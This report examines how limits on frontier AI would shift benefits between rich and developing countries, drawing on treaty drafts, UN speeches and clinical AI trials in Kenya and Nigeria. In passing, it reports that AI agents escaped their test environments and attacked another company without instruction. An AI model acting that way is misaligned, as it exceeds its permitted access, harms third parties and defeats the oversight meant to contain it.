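# How the forgone benefits of AI restraint fall across rich and poor countries

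## What AI restraint is and how its cost can be counted

AI restraint is any deliberate limit on how fast or how far companies and governments develop, release or supply advanced artificial intelligence. Most limits under discussion concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. Developers in the United States and China, the two leading states in this field, build nearly all of them. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) cites Nighat Dad, who sat on the UN's scientific panel on AI, for the view that only a few firms, and the states where they are based, can slow the technology down. Everyone else would be affected by what they decide. The question for this report is which benefits rich and poor countries would each forgo if the leading states slowed AI.

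Governments of developing countries have pressed that question in New Delhi and at the UN. In this report, developing countries are those the World Bank classifies as low- or middle-income, except China, which is counted as a leading state. Answering the question requires first defining restraint and deciding how to compare losses, because "slowing AI" covers measures that have little in common, and two people can agree on every fact about a loss and still disagree about which country lost more.

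### Five forms of restraint

A cap forbids training or running AI above a stated level of computing power or capability. The most detailed example is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation that wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence (AI far smarter than humans at every cognitive task). The treaty, set out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would have a coalition led by the United States and China ban training runs that use more than 10^24 FLOP, or arithmetic operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. AI chips with more combined computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to be kept in a monitored facility.

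These thresholds are low enough that no developer could lawfully train DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120B again from scratch. According to the draft, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. People could keep using existing copies, and the draft includes exceptions for narrow applications such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues describe their numbers as guesses that negotiators would revise, and they list the loss of beneficial AI capabilities among their plan's drawbacks.

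Other treaty designs would let a single institution build models above a compute threshold, where Scher and colleagues would ban them. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes one proposal for a joint laboratory with sole permission to build models above 10^23 FLOP, and another for a multinational consortium with the same right above 10^24 FLOP. Under either design, the institution would still build advanced models, and a country's access to them would depend on the institution's terms.

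Pacing slows the development of frontier AI without capping how capable it can become. *How to pace the US frontier*, from the AI Futures Project, defines it as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level appear in a given jurisdiction. The term caught on through *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement in which employees of the frontier companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for pacing. The statement had 1,324 signatures by early August, according to Willison (2026). The signers wanted the option to buy time but did not ask anyone to use it yet. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they disagree on what pacing should mean. In a September letter, the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws called on the companies to start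 coordinating (New York State Assembly, 2026).

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, had signed in July and went further in the autumn. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems without being asked to. He proposed outside evaluators with employee-like access to each company, then common limits among companies in democratic countries, then an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments. He said none of this means halting training. He wrote that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capability could greatly reduce the risk, but he was describing the benefit of extra time, not proposing a schedule.

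The November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" and outlines a law instead. The law's speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one, except for safety work, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. A qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has meanwhile adopted its own 14-day wait and delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, as Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*. The proposed rule governs a company's internal use of the new model, so customers could have that model during the wait but would get the one after it later.

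The November outline also includes testing before release. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test frontier models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security, and regulators could block a release that posed an unacceptable risk. If a model passes, users wait only the weeks the test takes. If it fails, the test works like a cap. Amodei prefers this approach to compute caps. In his version, an agency would block models that cross capability thresholds without matching gains in safety. But he proposes no values for the thresholds, according to Diario TI, so nobody can yet say how many models would fail. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, observes that the major laboratories already test before release and doubts that a legal duty would have much force. If he is right, users would forgo very little under the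 duty but would also gain very little protection.

A government can also let a developer finish a model and then restrict access to it, for instance to approved customers. For open-weight models, any limit has to come before publication, because their developers publish the trained parameters, which anyone with the hardware can then run and adapt and nobody can recall. In a dispute over such models in July 2026, Anthropic said it had never advocated banning them, as Willison records, while Amodei called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of another. A crackdown could still reduce the supply of cheap open-weight models, to the extent that their makers rely on distillation.

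The remaining form of restraint restricts the supply of chips. Amodei wants to keep restrictions on advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment going to China, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. In November he backed three bills in this area, which thezvi names as MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. These measures target one rival, but the same tools can also enforce a worldwide cap. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose holding training below a threshold partly through supply-chain controls, licensing and export controls. Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, only parties may own or operate chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. A government that stayed out would still be legally free to train large models but would lose access to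 the chips it needs to do so.

### Delay, denial and the path not taken

The forgone benefit of restraint is the gain people would have had without it, minus the gain they have with it, added up year by year. Only one of these cases happens, so the gain in the other is always an estimate.

The unrestrained path includes any delays that companies would choose without a law. Anthropic already waits 14 days before it uses a new model to work on the next, so a law requiring 60 to 90 days would add 46 to 76 days for Anthropic, and only those extra days count as the law's effect. The unrestrained path may also include accidents and attacks that restraint would have prevented. These are counted separately, as harms avoided, because otherwise the word "benefit" would cover everything.

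Suppose an AI tool for reading chest X-rays would save 1,000 lives a year in some country once every clinic had it, and that reaching every clinic would take ten years. If restraint delayed the whole process by two years, 2,000 fewer lives would eventually be saved. The total doesn't depend on how long adoption takes. A country that took thirty years to adopt the tool would also lose 2,000 lives, only later and in smaller yearly amounts. This holds as long as restraint delays every stage of adoption equally and nothing better replaces the tool in the meantime. It fails where something else limits adoption. If the clinics will have no electricity for another five years, a tool delayed by two years would still arrive before they could use it.

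Denial differs from delay because the gap never closes, so the country loses 1,000 lives every year for as long as the ban lasts. In money terms, at a discount rate of 3 per cent, a two-year delay to a gain of $1 million a year has a present cost of about $1.9 million, while losing the same gain permanently costs about $33 million.

For an individual, a delayed benefit can amount to a lost one. Amodei mentions in his September essay that his father died of a disease for which a cure came a few years later. Any delay to a life-saving technology means that some people die before it arrives, so an average delay of two years understates what they lose.

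The proposals range in length from Anthropic's 14 days to a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, in a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) describes. Several have conditions instead of an end date. The superintelligence statement of October 2025, reprinted in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*, asks for a prohibition that would last until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. Scher and colleagues expect that their halt could last decades, and they think five years might not be enough. Both proposals are formally delays, but a person of sixty could fairly treat them as a denial of AI's benefits, because they might not live to see the delay end.

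Whether a compute cap delays AI capabilities or blocks them depends on whether research into better algorithms is also restricted. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third each year. If that trend continued under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, a model that takes four times the permitted amount today would fit under the cap in about 15 months, and one that takes a hundred times the amount would fit in a little over four years. The delay in years is the base-3 logarithm of the ratio between what the model needs and what the cap allows. The trend would probably weaken if nobody could run large experiments, so these delays are lower bounds. A cap on computing power alone would therefore only delay each capability. The draft treaty also restricts research into better algorithms, so a general model that needs more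 computing power than the cap allows would remain unavailable until the parties lift the restrictions.

### Who bears the cost, and in what unit

Economists use the word "incidence" to describe who ultimately bears a cost, which may not be the party the law imposes it on. If a city orders landlords to install sprinklers, the landlords pay the fitter, but if they then raise the rent to recover the money, their tenants bear the cost. The split depends on how easily each side can find an alternative. Landlords can't raise the rent much if their tenants have other flats to choose from.

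The same reasoning applies when a government orders a company to stop serving a model to foreign customers. The order binds the company, which loses sales, but the customers lose the model. A customer who could switch to a rival product of similar quality might lose a few days of work, while one who had built a service around the model and had no good substitute would lose much more. With chip export controls, the law binds the exporter and the would-be buyer abroad goes without, while a buyer in a third country might even find chips cheaper for a while because one large customer can no longer buy them. The text of a rule is therefore a poor guide to who bears the losses. If a treaty placed every obligation on laboratories in California and Beijing, much of the resulting loss could still fall on places where nobody trains frontier models.

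Which country loses more can also depend on whether the loss is measured in money, as a share of income, or in welfare or lives. For example, consider two hypothetical countries of ten million people each, where average income is $60,000 in one and $2,000 in the other. If a restraint costs the rich country $600 per person and the poor country $60, the rich country loses ten times as much money ($6 billion against $600 million), but the poor country loses three times as large a share of its income (3 per cent against 1 per cent).

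Losses measured in welfare usually compare the same way as losses measured as a share of income, or look larger still for the poor country, because economists assume that a dollar matters more to someone who has few of them. A count of lives can give a different result from both. More people may die in the rich country if its loss includes a delayed cancer drug and the poor country's is mostly the farm income that better weather forecasts would have brought. Population also matters, because a small loss per person adds up to a very large total in a country the size of India.

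Which of these units is right depends on the purpose. A government that wants compensation for signing a treaty has to name a sum of money. The complaint that restraint hurts the poor most is a claim about shares of income or welfare, so a larger dollar loss in the United States would not refute it.

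## What developing countries said in New Delhi and at the UN

When governments of developing countries object to how others handle AI, they may have any of three concerns. One is that slowing AI would deprive their people of gains in health, farming or schooling. Another is that a few governments and companies are writing the rules without them. The third is gatekeeping, in which the states and companies that already have advanced AI use safety limits to control who else gets it.

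Speakers often combine these complaints, but each calls for a different remedy. A government that fears lost gains wants weaker limits or compensation. A government that lacks a say wants to join the negotiations, where it might vote for a strict cap. A government that fears gatekeeping could accept a cap that applied equally to all countries, including the United States and China.

Only the complaint about lost gains concerns forgone benefits. To make it, a speaker has to claim both that AI would bring gains and that some limit would delay or remove them. Many speakers in New Delhi and New York said AI would bring gains, but very few said a limit would delay or remove them.

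### New Delhi, February 2026

The AI Impact Summit in New Delhi was the fourth global AI summit, after Bletchley Park in Britain, Seoul and Paris. It was the first in the Global South (a loose name for the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America), as Nolan reported in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). Britain had called the first meeting, in 2023, the AI Safety Summit, but India put "impact" in the title instead. A newsletter article, *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026), describes the result as a decisive shift from "theoretical hazards" to spreading AI's benefits around the world. Critics thought the same shift had displaced safety. Five months after the summit, OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments and attacked another company, which made the word "theoretical" out of date.

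S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at India's ministry of electronics and information technology, had already given a reason for the new emphasis when he said AI may be the Global South's last chance to grow rich before growing old. A poor country with a young population has a few decades when workers greatly outnumber pensioners and growth is easier than it will be later. Suppose a country has 25 such years left and needs ten of them to put a new technology to wide use. That leaves 15 years to benefit from it. A five-year delay would cut that to ten, and the country could not add the lost years at the end because its population would have aged by then.

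This is a stronger argument against delay than one in which every benefit simply arrives a little later. But it holds only if the AI that would make these countries rich does not exist yet, because most proposed limits on future models would leave today's tools in use.

The summit's main product was the New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact. NewsX's *What Is Delhi AI Declaration Signed by US, Russia, China* reproduces the preamble, whose motto is a Sanskrit phrase meaning welfare and happiness for all. The participants wrote that AI's promise "is best realized only when its benefits are shared by humanity". The declaration has seven pillars, which the Indian hosts called chakras. Bhavsar's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) lists democratising AI resources, economic growth, science, social empowerment and human capital among them. A pillar on secure and trusted systems covers safety. Global Government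 Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) also lists energy efficiency.

None of the declaration's pillars concerns a limit on AI capability or on the computing power a developer may use. The principles are voluntary, as CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* notes, and the signatories also pledged to respect national sovereignty, according to Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*. A government that endorsed the declaration in February could therefore later support or oppose such a limit without contradicting it.

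India announced 88 endorsers of the text on 21 February, including the United States, China, the European Union and Britain. The United States and China rarely agree on how to govern AI, so the fact that both endorsed the text also suggests that it asked little of either. Some headlines reported 88 countries, but India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, put the total at 86 countries and two international organisations, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). More joined afterwards. Global Government Forum counted 89 countries and the EU by 26 February, and Vikaspedia gives a later total of 91 countries and organisations.

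The declaration is therefore good evidence that governments want AI's benefits spread widely, but we can infer little from it about their views on restraint. The superintelligence statement, which proposed a halt, had come out four months earlier, but the frontier companies' employees did not publish their call for the tools to pace AI until July, and Amodei's essays came out in the autumn.

India had also acquired a financial stake in rapid growth. Vaishnaw said India had secured more than $250 billion in infrastructure investment commitments during the summit, according to NewsX, though the figure in Nolan's headline was $200 billion. Investors who build data centres expect to fill them with chips and customers, so a worldwide cap on training or a licensing regime for chips could lower their returns even if every Indian clinic and school kept the AI tools it already had.

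### Geneva, July 2026

The UN took up the question of who benefits at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Member states had promised such a forum in the Global Digital Compact of 2024, an agreement on digital cooperation, and the General Assembly then created it by resolution. It is a place for governments and other participants to share practices and discuss cooperation (United Nations, 2026). Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia co-chaired the meeting. More than 3,000 people attended, with delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*.

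López and Tammsaar found four areas of emerging agreement, which UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out:

- AI holds significant promise for development, provided that countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity, "not access alone".
- Persistent divides in computing power, connectivity, data, skills and institutions affect which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, and closing them will take sustained investment and cooperation.
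- Governments and developers must consider human rights, and the protection of children in particular, throughout the life of an AI system.
- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN offers a place to meet because every state belongs to it.

The co-chairs accept that AI's risks can outweigh its opportunities. They record four remedies (money, skills, cooperation and safeguards), and slowing AI is not one of them.

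AI restraint can affect a country's access to AI differently from its capacity to develop it. A country has access if, for example, its hospitals can use a good model that someone else built. It has capacity if its own engineers can build, adapt and inspect models, which requires chips, data and training. A limit on the next frontier model would have little effect on either in the short run. A limit on chip sales would damage capacity first, while access could continue through foreign companies' services. So a government that cares mainly about capacity may object strongly to a measure that would take very little from its citizens as users. CADE reports that the summary calls for moving beyond access towards the capacity "to develop, shape and govern AI", especially in developing countries.

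Two diplomats wrote the co-chairs' summary to record common ground among 163 delegations, so contested ideas were unlikely to appear in it. The summary does not mention pausing or pacing AI, which means that the co-chairs saw no emerging agreement for or against it, though delegates may still have raised the subject. The second Dialogue takes place in New York in May 2027.

### The General Assembly: a say in the rules and a share of the technology

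In the General Assembly's annual debate in September, 128 of the 194 statements mentioned AI, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Four years earlier, five delegations had mentioned it. Khalilur Rahman, the Bangladeshi foreign minister, who chaired the debate, said that many speakers had discussed AI in terms of governance, asking who builds it, who gains from it, who bears the risks and who must answer for any harm (The Straits Times, *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future*, 2026).

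The most common complaint in the speeches that reporters singled out was about having too little say in the rules for AI. Mia Mottley, prime minister of Barbados, said that a technology affecting every state "must be governed by rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape". The World Bank counts Barbados as a high-income country, but on this subject it argued alongside much poorer ones. Ronald Lamola, South Africa's foreign minister, said Africa must have a stake in shaping the rules, and connected this demand to the continent's critical minerals and its wish to process more of them at home. Both passages appear in *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026), a collection of extracts from national statements.

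Malaysia's foreign minister, Mohamad Haji Hasan, said the Global South could not simply become a place to put data centres while others made the decisions about AI, according to IANS's *India backs sovereign AI models at UN*. Data centres use water, energy and land, and he did not want developing countries to supply these while most of the profit went elsewhere. His complaint was about how the burdens and benefits of AI's growth are divided. If restraint meant that companies built fewer data centres, some of those burdens would shrink along with the benefits.

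None of these speakers asked for fewer rules, and some wanted more. Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, Türkiye's president, called a common international legal framework for AI "long overdue" and urged countries to agree on a UN convention. John Briceño, the prime minister of Belize, told the Assembly that AI could widen access to knowledge and improve public services if governments ran it well. He warned that poor governance could deepen inequality, displace workers and leave developing countries dependent on technologies and rules that others had designed. He added that national laws alone could not regulate a technology that crosses every border. If weak governance is the main threat to Belize's gains from AI, as Briceño suggested, a well-designed limit might protect them.

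Other speakers asked mainly for a share of the technology. Tarique Rahman, the prime minister of Bangladesh, asked for technology transfer, skills and affordable access, saying he did not want "today's digital divide to become tomorrow's artificial intelligence divide". Judith Suminwa Tuluka, the prime minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, used almost the same image and backed a proposed UN fund for building capacity. She also pointed to cobalt, a mineral that AI infrastructure depends on. Laos wanted AI to build local technical skills and respect national priorities. Cameroon linked access to new technology with reform of the international financial system.

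These requests describe a loss that is already happening without any restraint. A Bangladeshi farmer who cannot afford a connection forgoes the benefits of AI today, and would still forgo them even if no laboratory in California slowed down. The request for access becomes an argument against restraint only if the speaker also shows that slower progress at the frontier would make access worse. Rahman did not show this in the passages that Jahangir and Hendrix quote, and neither did Suminwa.

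The UN's secretary-general, António Guterres, compared AI to climate change and said developing countries should have an equal voice on both. He called the two crises chapters of one story about power and who is denied it. The comparison is more useful for thinking about voice than about cost. In climate talks, poorer countries have spent decades arguing about what emission limits would do to their growth and who should pay for it, but hardly anyone had begun to make that argument about limits on AI.

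### Nigeria, Argentina and India

Nigeria seemed to come closest to rejecting every proposal to slow AI. On 24 September its vice-president, Kashim Shettima, read out a statement by President Bola Tinubu with a line that, taken alone, sounds like such a rejection: "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia."

The full text, published as allAfrica's *Nigeria's Address At 81st United Nations General Assembly (Full Text)* (2026), is milder. Tinubu went on to compare AI to a knife, which can kill in an assailant's hands and save a life in a surgeon's. He said people could use AI to wage war or to transform health care, education, agriculture, governance and productivity. He attributed much of the anxiety about AI to distrust among nations and people, and invited the world to work with young Nigerians to direct the technology towards human advancement. In his two paragraphs on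 AI, he did not mention a pause, a cap or pacing, or estimate what Nigeria would lose from any of them.

Two paragraphs earlier, he had been much more exact about climate. He rejected what he called a false choice between development and climate action, and noted that Africa emits less than 4 per cent of greenhouse gases but suffers out of proportion to that share. Developing countries must industrialise, he said, and richer ones should support low-carbon growth with technology and finance as a shared responsibility, not as charity. That passage has all the parts of an argument about who bears the burden of a limit: the limit, its cost, a reason why the cost is unfair and a view of who should pay. Nigeria could easily make the same case about AI, since the leading states build the risky systems and Nigeria does not, but in September it had not done so.

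Javier Milei, Argentina's president, objected to restraint far more directly. He said that giving governments control over AI innovation would grant some people "the power to limit what everyone else can create". Argentina would promise not to regulate in advance, limit the liability of companies that operate AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) and offer tax incentives. On Milei's view, restraint means losing whatever people would have created. But he objects to government control in general, so his argument would apply equally to a regulator in Washington and does not depend on Argentina being poorer than the United States. He gave no reason to think the losses would fall hardest on developing countries.

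S. Jaishankar, India's external affairs minister, told the Assembly on 26 September that each nation has the right to shape its own AI ecosystem, "with the development of its own models" and with deployment strategies that suit its goals. NDTV's *Every Nation Has Right To Shape Its AI Ecosystem* gives the passage at length. He called AI a driver of human empowerment and prosperity, but said its misuse was worsening bias. He also said technology had become a source of anxiety when it was meant to bring hope.

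Whether this right conflicts with restraint depends on the form of restraint. If the leading states paced only their own frontier models, India could go on building its own and might catch up a little. The waiting period that Amodei proposes would barely affect a country whose models are well behind the frontier. A worldwide cap, such as the compute thresholds in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, would bind Indian laboratories too if India joined. Jaishankar did not say whether the right has an upper limit. If it has none, which is the literal reading, no Indian government could sign such a treaty without giving up the right.

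A few days earlier he had told a meeting of Global South countries that they should not accept "choke points" in supply chains, finance or connectivity, and that nobody should deny their right to industrialise. Hindustan Times reports that he made seven points, including that AI must not create new divides and that the Global South needs a place in decisions about its future. He spoke of choke points in general and did not mention AI chips. But nearly every scheme to enforce a compute cap controls who can buy chips, so a government that rejects choke points on principle would find the enforcement hard to accept even if it supported the cap.

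### The Security Council and the fear of gatekeeping

On 23 September, during the Assembly's debate, France convened the Security Council's first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. The speakers included Amodei, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, and Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI.

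According to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026), Amodei asked the Council for a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing models, better verification and a system for reporting serious incidents. The article's list of his requests does not include a limit on the speed of AI development. Altman conceded that the most important decisions could not be left to "labs in San Francisco alone", which matched much of what developing countries were asking for.

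The United States did not share this view. According to the Center on International Cooperation, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that international talks on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He preferred that governments build up their own expertise and exchange good practice. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulatory frameworks and cooperation across borders. If Washington keeps AI governance national, South Africa and Barbados will have no part in the decisions that matter most, so the complaint about lacking a voice will remain whether American companies slow down or speed up.

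Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, the Congolese foreign minister, told the same meeting that developing countries could not be "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere" and should not simply receive standards that they had little part in shaping. She wanted to avoid repeating the economic imbalances of earlier decades. Her two complaints were about who makes the technology and who makes the rules, and a treaty could satisfy either without the other. For example, an agreement that gave DR Congo a vote on safety standards would not improve its ability to build models.

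Ishaq Dar, Pakistan's deputy prime minister and foreign minister, was the speaker who explicitly addressed pacing. He took the calls for it seriously but said that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026) reports his argument more fully. If a few countries or companies set the pace of frontier AI while restrictions hold everyone else back, existing divides will widen, and a safety agenda could become a strategy of "technological exclusion".

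That argument depends on both of its conditions. If a few set the pace but nobody restricts the others, the others can catch up while the leaders wait. If restrictions bind everyone, including the leaders, the gap stays roughly the same. Dar therefore objects to unequal restraint, not to slowing AI. In the same speech he said that humans must stay in control of AI, including by limiting the speed and nature of its future capabilities, an endorsement of restraint that few national leaders have matched.

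He also argued that because the risks of uncontrolled AI would fall on everyone, decisions about managing them could not be left to a "handful of companies or capitals." He asked for open forums with universal participation under the UN. This repeats the complaint about voice, but representation can also guard against gatekeeping, because a country with a say in the rules can check that the restrictions are no tighter for outsiders than for insiders.

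Some proposals do fit the pattern that worried him. Amodei's plan begins with companies in democratic countries and keeps the chip controls on China. Those controls don't target Pakistan, but they could affect a third country that buys Chinese chips or models, even though it had no part in the decision.

Pakistan has reason to watch that channel, because it has been hedging. Dar reminded the Council that his country is a founding member of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, which was set up on China's initiative. Another speaker gave an example of why a second supplier is useful. Clément Delangue, co-founder of Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents attacked in July, said his staff had relied on a Chinese model in their defence because it had fewer restrictions than comparable American tools, according to The Business Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security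 risks as systems grow more powerful*. An American safety limit had hindered a legitimate user, who lost little because a substitute was available. A developing country in the same position would also lose little, as long as China kept supplying the substitute. An agreement between the United States and China to limit both their models is the one most likely to slow AI, but it would also remove that substitute and leave countries that fear gatekeeping without an alternative.

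### Statements since October, and a count

Pakistan raised AI again at least twice in November. In the Assembly's Fourth Committee, its diplomat Amanat Ali said that AI could speed up development and widen access to knowledge, but that people could also use it to deceive the public. He defended states' right to regulate their own digital environments, as Arab News' *Pakistan warns of tech giants’ influence on online discourse amid conflicts, Islamophobia* reports. On 24 November Ambassador Syed Haider Shah told the Security Council that all states, including developing ones, should take part in the "democratic, inclusive and equitable development" of emerging technologies. He called for restraint in military uses of AI, above all in nuclear weapons, where he said decisions must remain with humans. News' *Nuclear weapons must remain under human control* (2026) reports the speech. Neither account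 mentions pacing or gatekeeping. Pakistan still wanted a share of the technology and a say over it in November, but it had made its remark about pacing at the September session, when the heads of the AI companies were in the room.

The positions on AI described above from the September meetings came from thirteen governments: Argentina, Bangladesh, Barbados, Belize, Cameroon, DR Congo, India, Laos, Malaysia, Nigeria, Pakistan, South Africa and Türkiye. Three of them connected restraint to a loss. Argentina did so explicitly, but for reasons unrelated to poverty. Pakistan did so only for unequal restraint. Nigeria implied a loss when it spoke of surrendering its technological future, but did not say what would cause it. The other ten asked for a say, access, a treaty or, in India's case, the freedom to build its own models. None of the thirteen said that a particular limit would take away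 a specific gain in health, farming or schooling.

The count is limited because it covers only 13 of the 128 delegations that raised AI, and journalists chose most of the lines. Journalists tend to pick the sharpest lines, however, so a speech that spelled out the benefits lost through restraint would have had a good chance of being noticed. Diplomats may also hold views that they leave out of a short address. Nigeria's statement, for example, had two paragraphs on AI and also covered wars, debt and the climate.

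Negotiators may therefore find some of these governments open to a cap. Those that asked for a vote and computing power have not said they would refuse one, and Pakistan has come close to saying it would accept a fair one. India is harder to satisfy, because a say in the decision and subsidies would not restore the freedom that a worldwide cap removes. Commentators often say that the Global South as a whole believes restraint would hurt the poor most. That claim still needs evidence, which those countries' governments did not supply in New York, of how large the gains from AI are in poor countries and how much of those gains depends on models that nobody has built yet.

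## Measured gains in health, farming and schooling

The best evidence on what AI does for people in developing countries comes from field trials, in which researchers give a tool to some clinicians, pupils or businesses and withhold it from others. There are still few such trials, and their results are more modest than the benefits claimed in most announcements about AI and development.

Much of that gap comes from confusing reach with effect. Reach is the number of people who get a tool or its output, and effect is the difference it makes to them. Researchers estimate effect by comparing those people with similar people who went without. A government can text a rain forecast to millions of farmers and have no effect if they would have sown on the same day anyway. Effects can also fade, so a lasting outcome, such as a pupil still reading better a year later, needs separate evidence. A count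 of forgone benefits should rest on effects and lasting outcomes, because people who would not have benefited from a tool lose no benefit by going without it.

The kind of AI also matters, because most of the limits under discussion target new general-purpose models. Some of the tools below are prediction software that does one job, such as forecasting rain or spotting disease on an X-ray. Others run on large language models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

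### Advice for clinicians in Nairobi

Penda Health, a social enterprise, has run primary and urgent care clinics in Nairobi since 2012. Its patients usually see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma and often no senior colleague to ask. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, compared with 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD.

Penda first tried decision trees that put reminders about common conditions on officers' screens, but fixed rules didn't work well for such varied cases. Its next system let officers ask a language model for advice. The current version, AI Consult, checks notes as officers write them and shows a red alert if something looks wrong or harmful.

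Korom and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits to 15 of Penda's clinics. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors than colleagues without it. These are large reductions, but reviewers identified the errors by reading patients' records afterwards, so the figures measure the care clinicians recorded rather than what happened to patients. Korom works for Penda, and OpenAI, which makes the underlying model, was a partner in the study. Both ties are reasons to want a test with more outsiders involved, though they don't make the result wrong.

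*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a randomised trial from the same year. The researchers assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025, and experts judged whose treatment had failed within 14 days. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients whose officer had the AI (2.2 per cent) and for 94 of 4,654 whose officer did not (2.0 per cent).

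The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the AI, but that comparison is misleading because the two groups of officers saw most of their patients at different clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, officers with the AI saw 1,088 patients and those without it saw 401. At the Pipeline clinic, they saw 90 and 585. If failures were more common where the AI group did most of its work, the raw comparison would make the tool look worse than it was.

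After adjusting for clinic and officer, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the AI (odds ratio 0.77). The 95 per cent confidence interval, 0.55 to 1.08, includes 1, which would mean no difference, so the trial did not establish a benefit. The estimate is equivalent to about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. A large short-term benefit is therefore unlikely, but a small one is possible.

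The AI tool did improve the records. When experts reviewed 2,000 visits, the odds that they judged the diagnosis appropriate were 1.74 times as high with the tool, and the odds for the treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. But officers with the tool prescribed antibiotics for fever no more accurately than those without it, and they were no more likely to diagnose high blood pressure or child malnutrition.

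One likely reason is that officers often disregarded good advice. The experts also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918. The officers followed it fully in 195 cases and partly in 573. The experts thought the officer's decision about whether to follow the advice was justified in 284.

The model itself cost about 4 US cents per patient, and antibiotic spending was about 15 cents lower per patient in the AI group. On those figures the tool saves more than it costs, but Agweyu and colleagues acknowledge that the full cost of owning such a system would be higher. A clinic without electronic records would have to buy a records system first.

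A 14-day trial can also miss benefits that take longer to appear. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinical officer named Njeri heard an unusual sound through her stethoscope and referred an infant to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. She credits AI Consult and says she would have missed it on any other day. An early referral like that might matter greatly to the child without changing the number of treatment failures counted two weeks later. But this is one case, and nobody can say what Njeri would have done without the tool. Agweyu and colleagues report that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in deaths and hospital admissions.

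### Clinics in Kano

A study at two private clinics in the city of Kano, in northern Nigeria, gives a reason to be wary of improvements that appear only in patients' records (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, 2026). Between January and May 2025, a community health worker examined each of 660 patients, drafted a care plan, and revised it after reading comments from a language model. Each patient therefore had one plan from before the AI's advice and one from after it.

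A doctor then saw the same patient, made an independent plan and gave the treatment. Later the doctor rated the health worker's two plans without knowing which was which. A software error spoiled the random labelling at first, so these ratings cover 491 patients. Because the doctor alone decided the treatment, the study could compare the quality of the plans but not measure any effect on patients' health.

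The health workers liked the advice and used it, changing the diagnosis in 41 per cent of their notes and the prescriptions in 54 per cent. Three academic doctors who judged a sample of cases from the written notes also preferred the revised plans. But the doctors who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement.

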